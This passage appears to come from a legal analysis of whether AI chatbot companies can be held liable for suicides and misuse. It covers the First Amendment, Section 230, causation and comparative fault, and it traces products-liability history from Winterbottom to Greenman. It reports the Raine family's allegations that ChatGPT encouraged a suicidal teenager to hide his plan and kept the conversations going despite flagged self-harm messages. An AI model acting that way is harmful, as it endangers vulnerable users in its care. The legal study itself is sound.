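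Much of the test carries over, since the plaintiff still identifies a feature, proposes an alternative and weighs false alarms against the harm prevented. Feasibility would be fairly easy to show, because Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced filters against biological-weapons help for some of their models in 2025, and a rival's working filter is good evidence that a company without a filter could have added one. The victims would not need to be customers, because Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in West v. Caterpillar Tractor (1976), a decision Conway cited.

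Public health records and millions of conversations give some idea of how often suicidal users die, but nobody has comparable records of pandemics started with a chatbot's help. Informed experts could easily differ by a factor of a thousand on the probability of one, which is the gap between the two results above. An actual attack would change the argument, because Barker allows a California jury to judge a design with hindsight, and jurors who had lived through an epidemic would be unlikely to call the risk remote. But a company deciding beforehand whether to pay for a filter can choose to believe the low estimate.

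A jury verdict that OpenAI's instruction to stay in the conversation with suicidal users was defective would not decide whether its pathogen filter is defective, since safeguards in the same model can differ in quality. The remedies can also conflict. The Raines object to ChatGPT's memory, but a system that connects a user's conversations over several weeks is more likely to detect someone collecting weapons instructions in small pieces.

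If an appeals court held that a chatbot's rules for dangerous conversations are part of its design, and that a jury may compare them with safer rules, victims of an attack could rely on that holding to have a jury consider whether a chatbot's weapons filter was defective. They would still have to prove that it was.

### The First Amendment

AI companies also argue that the First Amendment, which limits civil damages as well as criminal penalties for speech, protects chatbot output even if the design is bad. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* (Calvert, 2025) describes Character Technologies' motion to dismiss, which relied on past decisions dismissing suits that blamed media companies' speech for a minor's suicide or homicide. The company also invoked its users' right to receive speech. Calvert notes that this argument let the court avoid deciding whether the speaker is the chatbot or its creators.

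Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which Barrett questioned whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it hands content decisions to an AI system.

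This is one of the weaker parts of her order. Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that Barrett's opinion is not law. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, raises a more practical objection in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She argues that if chatbot output had no protection, governments could restrict it based on the views it expressed. A higher court would probably want to avoid that result, and might well protect at least some output.

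AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims would fail unless plaintiffs could prove incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. It is hard to see how the families could prove that about software.

The families mainly reply that they are suing over design. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the judge who upheld the verdict against Meta took that view, writing that Moody did not address liability for harm from a platform's design features. Meta expects to win on appeal.

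Plaintiffs in misuse cases have another argument, because the First Amendment does not protect all instructions. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and no AI developer is likely to concede that. Still, step-by-step help for one attacker is less like ordinary publishing than a printed manual is. In the Florida State University case, a victim's widow is already arguing that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

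### Section 230 and Lemmon v. Snap

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law fits chatbots poorly because they write their own replies. Reason quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, as saying that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the content. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. Conway's order does not discuss the law.

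One counterargument is that the chatbot could count as a separate speaker, so its words would be somebody else's, but that would leave injured people with nobody to sue. The law professor Eugene Volokh makes a similar objection about libel, warning that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse" for the person libelled. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument than OpenAI, because its users write the names and descriptions of many characters. But Garcia alleged that even those characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

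Section 230 protection may depend on whether a company's AI helped create harmful content or only spread it. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two suits that blamed Meta for fraudulent investment ads, on which the same federal judge ruled on the same day in March 2026. The judge rejected the section 230 defence in the first suit, where the plaintiffs said Meta's AI had helped write the ads, and dismissed the second, where they said its algorithm had merely spread them. The plaintiffs in the first suit later lost anyway. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) adds that the court treated the amount of AI contribution as a question of fact, so a company could still win on this defence after the evidence is in.

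Defendants can lose the Section 230 defence if the claim is not about publishing. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of boys killed in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. They alleged that the filter and the app's system of rewards together encouraged reckless driving. The court let the suit proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was "fully independent" of its role in publishing other people's content. The digital-rights group EFF stresses that the ruling covers defective tools and gives no claim over content that other people make with them.

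The Massachusetts high court reached a similar result in 2026, unanimously allowing claims that Meta had designed Instagram to exploit children's vulnerabilities, according to *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*. Many other courts disagree, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* points out.

A company that claims section 230 protection has to argue that the words came from somebody else, which conflicts with the simplest First Amendment defence, that the words are the company's own. The Garcia defendants avoided this conflict by relying on users' right to listen.

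In a misuse case, a developer might try to revive a section 230 defense by arguing that the dangerous information came from scientific papers in the model's training data. That could work if the model had only reproduced a published passage. The defense would be much harder to make if the model had answered follow-up questions and corrected the attacker's mistakes, because section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for developing the information.

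## Whether the chatbot caused the death

Families who overcome First Amendment and section 230 defenses still have to prove causation, which may be the hardest part of a suicide case. People who kill themselves have usually been struggling with several problems at once, so a defendant can nearly always point to a cause other than its chatbot. A family has to prove both factual cause (the death would not have happened without the chatbot) and legal or proximate cause (the link between the chatbot and the death is not too remote).

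### Whether the death would have happened anyway

To decide factual cause, a jury compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. The Raines therefore need to show that Adam would probably be alive if OpenAI had, for example, kept its old rule of refusing to discuss self-harm. They do not need to show that he would be alive if ChatGPT had never existed. OpenAI can reply that Adam would have looked elsewhere if ChatGPT had turned him away. It told the court that he had already found information about suicide on another AI service and on a website.

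California judges ask jurors whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct can be one cause among many if it is more than trivial, but it is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Statistics alone will rarely satisfy this test. In the invented example of a crisis-counselling safeguard, counsellors would have prevented 40 of the 160 deaths among users whose danger the system detected. A jury could call a chatbot defective for lacking that safeguard, but each of the 160 families could show only a 25% chance that the safeguard would have saved their relative. In medical cases, courts in California and Florida have refused to award damages for losing a less-than-even chance of survival. On the statistics alone, all 160 families would lose, although 40 of the deaths were avoidable.

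Families therefore need evidence about the person who died, and chat logs provide far more than is available in most suicide cases. The Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC quote an exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plan and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. If the full transcript confirms this account, the exchange is strong evidence of factual cause because it identifies a specific way he might have survived.

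Other chat logs will be weaker evidence of causation. Mathias Habib's father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias wrote on the back of a painting that the flourishing mind suffers among people. The overlap suggests that the conversations influenced how he thought, but it falls far short of showing that he would have lived without them.

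### Whether suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. In Scheffer v. Railroad Company (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself about eight months later while mentally ill, and the US Supreme Court held that the railway was not responsible for his death.

Courts have since made exceptions, including one for hospitals with patients in their care. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court also allowed liability when a defendant intended to cause serious mental distress and the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The court limited liability more for defendants who were merely careless. They are liable if their carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, but not if the person understood the act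 and could have resisted it.

This rule is a serious problem for the Raines, who plead negligence and defective design but no intent to cause distress. The Ninth Circuit applied it in Corales v. Bennett (2009) and rejected a mother's claim over her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after a school official threatened him over truancy. The weeks of planning before Adam's death help the family argue breach, because OpenAI had many chances to step in, but they also make the death look less like the result of an uncontrollable impulse.

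The family's better argument comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which makes defendants responsible for the kinds of harm that made their conduct careless. If keeping a suicidal teenager talking is careless, it is careless mainly because the teenager may die by suicide, so it would be odd to excuse OpenAI because that happened. OpenAI would also struggle to call suicide unforeseeable when it had written rules for conversations about suicide. This approach seems sounder, but a California court would have to extend it beyond hospitals, and in *Nally* the state's Supreme Court declined to extend it to pastors.

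### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company made three main arguments, and the family disputes them all.

OpenAI argued that Adam broke its terms of use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also argued that, if anything about ChatGPT caused the harm, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used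 ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Edelson has the stronger argument here. OpenAI prohibited users from discussing self-harm in this way, but the family says it also instructed ChatGPT to stay in such conversations. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if it was too extraordinary to foresee, and OpenAI's original refusal rule suggests that it foresaw this use in 2022. OpenAI's terms are also weak as a contract because California lets minors back out of most contracts.

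OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he trusted had ignored his repeated requests for help. The family does not need to dispute all of this, because a careless defendant is liable for making an existing condition worse. Edelson PC points to the change in Adam's use after February 2025, when OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. He went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold.

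That timing is suggestive, but a teenager whose depression was deepening might have written more, and more darkly, whatever the rules were. Adam's use before and after the earlier change, in May 2024, can't be compared in this way because he didn't begin using ChatGPT regularly until that September.

The lawyers also quote Sam Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week die by suicide after probably talking about it with ChatGPT. The estimate does little to prove causation, because Altman got it by taking the number of suicides worldwide and assuming that about a tenth of those people used ChatGPT. He would have reached the same number if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

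OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. The family's lawyers say ChatGPT often gave no warning. They add that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 with over 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ended the conversations, alerted his parents or required a human to take over.

The referrals are decent evidence that OpenAI had not ignored the danger. They undercut any claim that one more warning to Adam would have saved him, but they also support the family's view that ChatGPT needed to do something other than give advice and continue the conversation. The Raines have a separate argument about warnings to parents, who could have monitored or stopped his use.

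Both sides are choosing extracts from the same transcripts. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the chats in the complaint "require more context" and that it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

### Dividing the blame

OpenAI also raised comparative fault, which lets a jury divide responsibility among everyone whose carelessness contributed to an injury. It blamed Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and the "failure of others to respond" to his distress, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Under this rule, a jury could find that ChatGPT helped cause the death and still award the family little.

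How much the company pays depends on the state. Suppose a jury values the parents' loss of companionship at $10 million and puts 55% of the fault on the teenager, 30% on the chatbot company and 15% on other people. In California the company would pay 30%, or $3 million, because defendants there pay only their own share of losses that have no market price. In Florida the parents would probably get nothing, because a 2023 law bars most claims by people who are more than half at fault for their own harm.

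Juries judge a minor's conduct against that of a reasonable child of the same age, which should limit Adam's share of the fault. Some courts go further when the defendant was responsible for preventing self-harm. In Cowan v. Doering (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for the act it was supposed to prevent. A chatbot company would argue that it never took on a hospital's responsibility to prevent self-harm.

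### How mock jurors share out blame

None of the chatbot suicide suits has reached a jury, but a preregistered experiment published in November 2026 tested how people divide fault when AI is involved. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four scenarios: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide it again. In the last round, the researchers explained legal rules about shared fault and showed the financial result of each division.

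In the first round, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI system in at least one scenario. Three participants divided fault over the leaked manuscript identically, with 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the AI system, one moved its whole 15% to the company, and another spread it roughly in proportion among the other three parties. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

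Of the 97 answers that blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) did not shift all of its share of the blame to the company. That figure overstates the problem because it includes people who kept the other shares in proportion. On a stricter measure that excludes them, blame shifted disproportionately to the victim, the user or both in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

Learning the legal rules had little effect on how jurors divided fault. One rule, similar to Florida's, barred recovery by victims who were at least 50% at fault, and the researchers found no clear sign that jurors lowered the victim's share to avoid that result. Across all the rules they tested, 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who got paid. These results give a Florida family little reason to expect a sympathetic jury to adjust its percentages so that they can recover.

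The experiment had no suicide scenario, lawyers or deliberation, so it cannot predict a verdict in the Raine case, but it may reveal a risk specific to chatbot suicides. The victim and the user in the experiment were mostly different people, and participants could blame either. Adam Raine was both, so any blame that jurors shifted to the user or the victim would count against his family. Jurors might do this without anyone noticing, because a verdict form does not list the AI system as an option.

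### The social media verdicts

The nearest real example is K.G.M.'s case against Meta and YouTube, which Judge Kuhl tried in Los Angeles. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, according to EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case*. The injury in dispute was depression. According to a lawyers' article for Thomson Reuters (2026), the central question from the outset was whether the companies' designs or K.G.M.'s own life and background had caused it.

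On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it had failed to give an adequate warning, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., according to Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). A second form from the court records the same findings about YouTube. The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and found that the companies had acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026).

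Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, added another $3 million, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*. Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*, which leaves $1.8 million for YouTube.

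Google and Meta asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on June 9, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., says she held that the evidence was sufficient for the jury to find Instagram's design a substantial factor. An appeals court could still overturn the verdict.

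Meta also lost a trial in New Mexico that spring, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes. The state brought that suit, so it is less useful for understanding how jurors decide whether a design caused one person's illness.

K.G.M.'s verdict is encouraging for the chatbot families because jurors accepted that a design could be a substantial cause of an illness that has many causes. But K.G.M. is alive, so the companies could not invoke the suicide rule. The next trials may also go differently. In September 2026 the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. OpenAI would want jurors to hear similar evidence about its users' lives, and whether the judge admits it could decide a close case.

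### What a ruling on causation would mean for other cases

If a jury decides that Adam would have died anyway, OpenAI wins, but the general duty in section 1714 would still apply to the next plaintiff. Future plaintiffs would wait longer for a ruling on whether a duty exists, because an appeals court can assume that it does and uphold the verdict on causation alone. Several such defeats could leave the law on duty as unsettled as it is now.

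If the Raines won on factual cause, the finding would rest on months of private conversation between one teenager and ChatGPT. It would do little to help someone prove that a model made the difference in creating a pathogen or carrying out a hack, because that dispute would be about technical help and whether the attacker could have got it elsewhere.

Rulings on legal cause could affect many more cases, because judges can decide them as rules. If a California appeals court replaced the uncontrollable-impulse test with the Restatement's approach, a user's deliberate act would not excuse a company whose safeguards were supposed to prevent that act. Victims of a user's crime would want to cite the same reasoning, although a separate body of law covers criminal acts.

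The argument about terms of use could have an equally broad effect in OpenAI's favour. AI companies' terms typically prohibit building weapons and breaking into computers as well as self-harm. If a court held that a user's breach of those terms relieves the company of responsibility, AI companies could defeat nearly any misuse claim by citing terms they wrote themselves.

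## How MacPherson, Escola and Greenman turned narrow rulings into general duties

Victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic could use a ruling for one of the families suing over chatbots only if later courts read it broadly. American courts have read rulings on dangerous products this way before. In 1852 New York's highest court let a woman recover damages over a mislabelled jar of medicine, and by the mid-1970s most states held manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from nearly any defective product.

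### A mail coach and a jar of poison

In August 1840, a mail coach broke down on its way to Holyhead, in Wales, and threw its driver, Winterbottom, from his seat, laming him for life. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it safe. Winterbottom worked for other contractors, who provided the horses and drivers. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the English Court of Exchequer held that Winterbottom could not sue Wright because they had no contract with each other. Lawyers call this requirement of a direct contract privity.

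The judges worried about how many people might sue. A train had recently crashed near Versailles, and Wright's lawyer warned that every victim might have a claim against the maker of the defective axle, as they could today. Lord Abinger foresaw "absurd and outrageous consequences" without limit, and Baron Alderson said that if the court went one step beyond the contract, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty". Abinger accepted that the driver might have no remedy against anyone.

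In *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, found that a dealer owed a duty to someone with whom he had no contract. A doctor had prescribed extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine, for Mary Ann Thomas, but the jar her husband bought contained belladonna, a deadly poison, and she nearly died. Winchester, the dealer who had mislabelled it, argued that he had no contract with her, since the jar had passed through two other dealers before reaching her. Chief Judge Charles Ruggles replied that those dealers were never in danger, because they were not going to swallow the medicine. By mislabelling it, Winchester had "put human life in imminent danger", so his duty came from the nature of his business and not from a sale.

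Ruggles kept the exception narrow. He wrote that a careless wagon builder would still owe nothing to someone who hired the wagon from a later owner, and that a blacksmith would owe nothing to someone who hired a badly shod horse. One of his colleagues agreed with the result only because a statute made it a crime to sell belladonna without a poison label.

### MacPherson: a car wheel

Over the next six decades the same court sometimes applied the poison exception to things other than poisons. It allowed suits over a badly built scaffold in 1882, an exploding bottle of aerated water in 1908 and an exploding coffee urn in 1909. It rejected other claims, including one by a plaintiff injured when a saw's balance wheel broke after five years.

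Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, the car collapsed, and he was thrown out and injured. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Buick argued that the poison exception covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy.

In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) pointed out that nobody thinks of a coffee urn as an implement of destruction, and he restated the old cases as a general test. A product is a thing of danger if it is "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made". If its manufacturer also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests, the manufacturer must make it carefully, regardless of contract. Buick's theory would have protected only the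 dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car.

The MacPherson ruling was fairly narrow. It covered the maker of a finished product, and Cardozo said the danger had to be "not merely possible, but probable". He left open whether someone injured by a defective part could sue the company that made it. But he also wrote that the court no longer treated the duty to protect life as arising only from contract: "We have put its source in the law." Later lawyers could apply that sentence to almost any product.

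Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented in MacPherson. He argued that because the car had been going eight miles an hour, its bad wheel was no more dangerous than one on a horse-drawn carriage, whose maker would not have been liable. He wanted any change in the law to come from the legislature.

Other courts followed at different speeds. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to let a Ford owner sue over a broken wheel spoke a few months later. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) recounts how even New York's intermediate appeals courts both helped and hindered the new rule. California's Supreme Court was applying the principle by 1934, while Massachusetts took until 1946. In Britain, the House of Lords recognised a manufacturer's duty to consumers in Donoghue v Stevenson (1932), a case about a snail allegedly found in a bottle of ginger beer, and Lord Macmillan cited both Thomas and MacPherson.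 New York's highest court extended the rule to parts in 1932, when it held a bottle manufacturer liable to someone injured by a bottle that another company had filled. That extension matters to any company whose AI model runs inside someone else's app.

### Escola: an opinion that nobody joined

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting Coca-Cola bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when one broke in her hand and severed nerves and muscles. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages, and a jury awarded her $2,900, according to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*. She could not show what the bottling company had done wrong, so she relied on res ipsa loquitur, a rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that seldom happens without it.

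In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict for Escola because the jury could infer negligence from the bottle's explosion. An engineer for the bottle manufacturer had testified that its tests of new bottles were "pretty near" infallible. This helped Escola because Chief Justice Phil Gibson reasoned that the bottling company could have tested the used bottles it refilled. The holding mainly helped other people injured by bottles. Gibson cited 18 earlier decisions on exploding bottles, in which courts had disagreed about whether to allow this inference.

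Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win but thought the court should stop requiring negligence in such cases. He argued that when jurors may infer carelessness despite strong evidence of care, courts are close to imposing strict liability without admitting it, which he called "needlessly circuitous". He preferred to impose it openly because an injury can ruin the person who suffers it, while a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. He added that consumers had no means of inspecting mass-produced goods and that sellers of bad food were already liable without fault. Traynor read MacPherson as a step toward strict liability, although Cardozo's rule required carelessness.

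No other justice joined him, and his proposal did not become law in California for 19 years.

### Greenman and section 402A

For Christmas in 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. Two years later he was using it to turn a piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. Experts testified that the machine's screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. The jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer.

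The manufacturer's main argument on appeal was that Greenman had given notice of his warranty claim too late, after ten and a half months. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, held that the notice rule did not apply between a consumer and a manufacturer he had never dealt with. That was enough to save the verdict, but Traynor went further and wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in the product injures someone.

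Traynor presented this rule as something courts were already applying, and cited cases on a grinding wheel, a vaccine, a surgical pin, hair dye, a skirt and an airplane. Most of those courts had relied on warranty, a concept from contract law, but had stopped requiring a contract, so he concluded that the liability belonged to tort. He referred readers to earlier writings, including his own Escola opinion, for the reasons behind the rule, and this time every justice agreed with him.

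William Prosser, the leading American tort scholar of the period, then spread the rule to other states through the second *Restatement of Torts*, which he was in charge of drafting for the American Law Institute. The drafts of section 402A at first imposed strict liability only for food, then also for products meant for intimate bodily use. The version the institute approved in 1964 and published in 1965 covered "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it, but 14 states adopted this section within three years and 41 within ten, according to *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025).

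Prosser cited 40 cases as proof that courts were already moving this way. Two decades later, the law professor George Priest checked them and found that only three, including Greenman, clearly supported strict liability, and that five others possibly did. In the rest, courts had relaxed privity but still relied on negligence or implied warranty. The citations were also somewhat circular, since Traynor's opinion in Greenman cited an article by Prosser, Prosser then cited Greenman, and Traynor was one of Prosser's advisers on section 402A.

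### How a narrow ruling becomes a general one

These cases suggest a fairly regular process. A court makes an exception to a rule because applying it would be hard to defend, as in Mary Thomas's case. Other plaintiffs argue that their cases are similar, and some win. Once there are enough exceptions, a high court identifies what they have in common and announces that as the rule. Scholars and Restatements then spread the rule to states whose courts never made the exceptions.

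The opinions that changed the law most went further than their cases required. If Cardozo had only added car wheels to the list of dangerous products that already included coffee urns, MacPherson would have mattered mainly to motorists. Similarly, an appeals court that ruled for the Raines could hold only that OpenAI should have kept its rule against discussing self-harm, or it could explain why a company that can foresee and control a danger in its model owes care to anyone the danger threatens.

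Historians disagree about how much of this happened. In *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, Lahav (2023) argues that privity was never the general American rule and that nineteenth-century manufacturers were ordinarily liable for negligence. She found 110 state cases before 1916 that mentioned Winterbottom. Only 25 involved products, and courts let the injured person's claim proceed in 14 of those. The plaintiffs who lost were mostly hurt at work or by buildings and installed equipment. Courts rejected privity in every case where a mass-produced product injured someone outside work.

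Her count is good evidence of who won, but weaker evidence of what judges thought the rule was. She acknowledges that some judges who ruled for injured people still called privity the general rule, and Ruggles plainly thought a wagon builder was not liable to strangers. She also did not study the federal courts, which were probably more favorable to manufacturers. Still, if she is broadly right, privity was mostly an argument that companies kept making and usually lost. AI companies that now ask for an exemption from the ordinary duty of care are in a similar position.

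Priest accepts that the law changed greatly but credits professors more than the gradual build-up of cases. In his account, scholars had agreed by the late 1950s that businesses should bear the cost of injuries from their products, and judges quickly adopted that view once Prosser had put it into a usable form. Critics reply that sympathy for consumers had been growing since the New Deal, or credit trial lawyers, who by the 1960s were sharing information about products cases through their national association. Pushaw defends Priest, arguing that slow trends do not explain why 41 states changed their law within a decade. That argument is strong for the 1960s but does not explain the six decades of New York cases before MacPherson.

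Priest also argues that the drafters of section 402A meant it mainly for manufacturing defects, since 51 of the 54 examples in its official comments involved them, and that courts began extending it to designs and warnings only in the late 1960s. The evidence in Greenman concerned the machine's design as well as its construction, so the distinction was unclear from the beginning. But if Priest is right, the chatbot families' strict-liability claims, which are all about design and warnings, depend on an expansion that the drafters did not plan.

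Nothing like the consensus of the 1950s exists on AI. The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, which could eventually give judges something to cite. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general tort law, which judges develop case by case, can already handle new technologies and that legislatures should mostly leave it alone. The history supports him on whether courts can adapt, but they took 64 years to get from Thomas to MacPherson, and each step came only after someone was hurt. Waiting for cases is a reasonable way to make law about exploding bottles but a bad way to make law about epidemics, where the first case might do the most harm.

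### Where the expansion stopped

Both Cardozo and Traynor refused to extend their own reasoning to people who had lost only money. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a lender sued accountants who had carelessly approved the books of a company that soon failed. Cardozo remarked that the assault on "the citadel of privity" was advancing quickly, but he rejected the negligence claim because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Lord Abinger had expressed a similar fear in 1842. In Seely v. White Motor (1965), two years after Greenman, Traynor held that strict liability did not cover a trucker's lost profits from a defective truck.

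The number of victims cannot be the whole explanation, because a car maker may injure thousands of people and owe a duty to all of them. Bodily injuries are limited to people who were physically in harm's way, while financial losses pass from one business to the next.

In Brown v. Superior Court (1988), the California Supreme Court limited strict liability for prescription drugs. The plaintiffs said that DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage, had injured them before birth. The court held that drug makers are not strictly liable for a drug's design, and are liable for failing to warn only if they knew or should have known of the danger. A comment to section 402A had already described drugs as products that nobody can make perfectly safe. The court added that strict liability might make companies raise prices or abandon useful drugs, and that some vaccine makers had struggled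 to get insurance.

AI companies could make a similar argument, since their models may help people discover treatments or write safer software. But a drug reaches patients only after a regulator has approved it and a doctor has prescribed it, while anyone can open a chatbot, which weakens the comparison. Even if courts fully accepted the argument, AI companies would still be liable for negligence, as drug companies were. Brown and Seely limited only strict liability, and neither court questioned the duty to avoid injuring people carelessly.

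Legislatures stopped other extensions of liability. Drake (2013), in *Tort Reform and American Political Economy*, concludes that judges drove most of the post-war growth in liability and that the reaction in the states defeated the larger aims of that expansion.

### Whether AI cases could follow the same path

Thomas, MacPherson, Escola and Greenman all became precedents because a defendant lost a jury trial and appealed to a state's highest court. No chatbot suicide case has got that far, and Character.AI and Google settled before they had to decide whether to appeal. Meta's challenge to the K.G.M. verdict follows the older pattern more closely. High courts also take fewer cases now. Marquette Lawyer (2022) reports that the supreme courts of five states cut their caseloads drastically after 1970 and have since chosen tort cases mainly for their intellectual interest and value in developing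 the law. A case on whether chatbot companies owe a duty of care would be attractive on both grounds, but it could settle first, and there may not be many others.

Similar facts also kept recurring in the product cases. By 1944, courts had decided enough exploding-bottle cases for judges to compare the decisions and notice when the distinctions between them made no sense. The chatbot suits are starting to repeat in the same way. The 33 coordinated cases share a defendant, and many make similar allegations about flattery, memory and conversations that should have ended.

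Catastrophic harm from AI offers courts almost no series of similar cases to build on. One attack could kill thousands but would give a court only one set of facts, and an epidemic has little in common with a power grid failure. If a series of related rulings ever develops, it will probably come from smaller crimes, such as shootings and thefts in which a chatbot helped.

Identifying the responsible company was easy in the classic cases. Winchester's jar had a label, and MacPherson knew he had bought a Buick. It is also easy in the suicide cases, because the conversations are stored in the user's account. After an attack planned with AI, investigators might find that the attacker had used several models, or had run one on a private computer and wiped it. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), where daughters of women who had taken DES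 could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills. The court let them sue several makers and divided the damages by market share. But the pills had the same formula, whereas AI models differ in the information they can provide and the requests they refuse, so dividing damages by market share would make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones. Harm from a loss of control might be easier to trace if the system was running on its developer's servers.

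Traynor argued for strict liability on the assumption that manufacturers could buy insurance. Insurers can price a risk when they have records of past losses and the losses do not all arrive at once. In a 1989 report, the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, warned that insurers facing unpredictable liability charge extra or leave the market. Wrongful-death claims against chatbot companies are new, but they are of a size that insurers know from other products. Insurers have no such records for a pandemic or a cyberattack on thousands of firms, and the losses would arrive together, so the argument that persuaded the court in Greenman would be much weaker there, though negligence liability does not depend on that argument.

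Victims of a catastrophe could build on the chatbot cases instead of starting their own line of precedent, just as MacPherson's suit over a car built on cases about poison and a coffee urn. California extended strict liability to bystanders in Elmore v. American Motors (1969), only six years after Greenman and seven years before Florida did.

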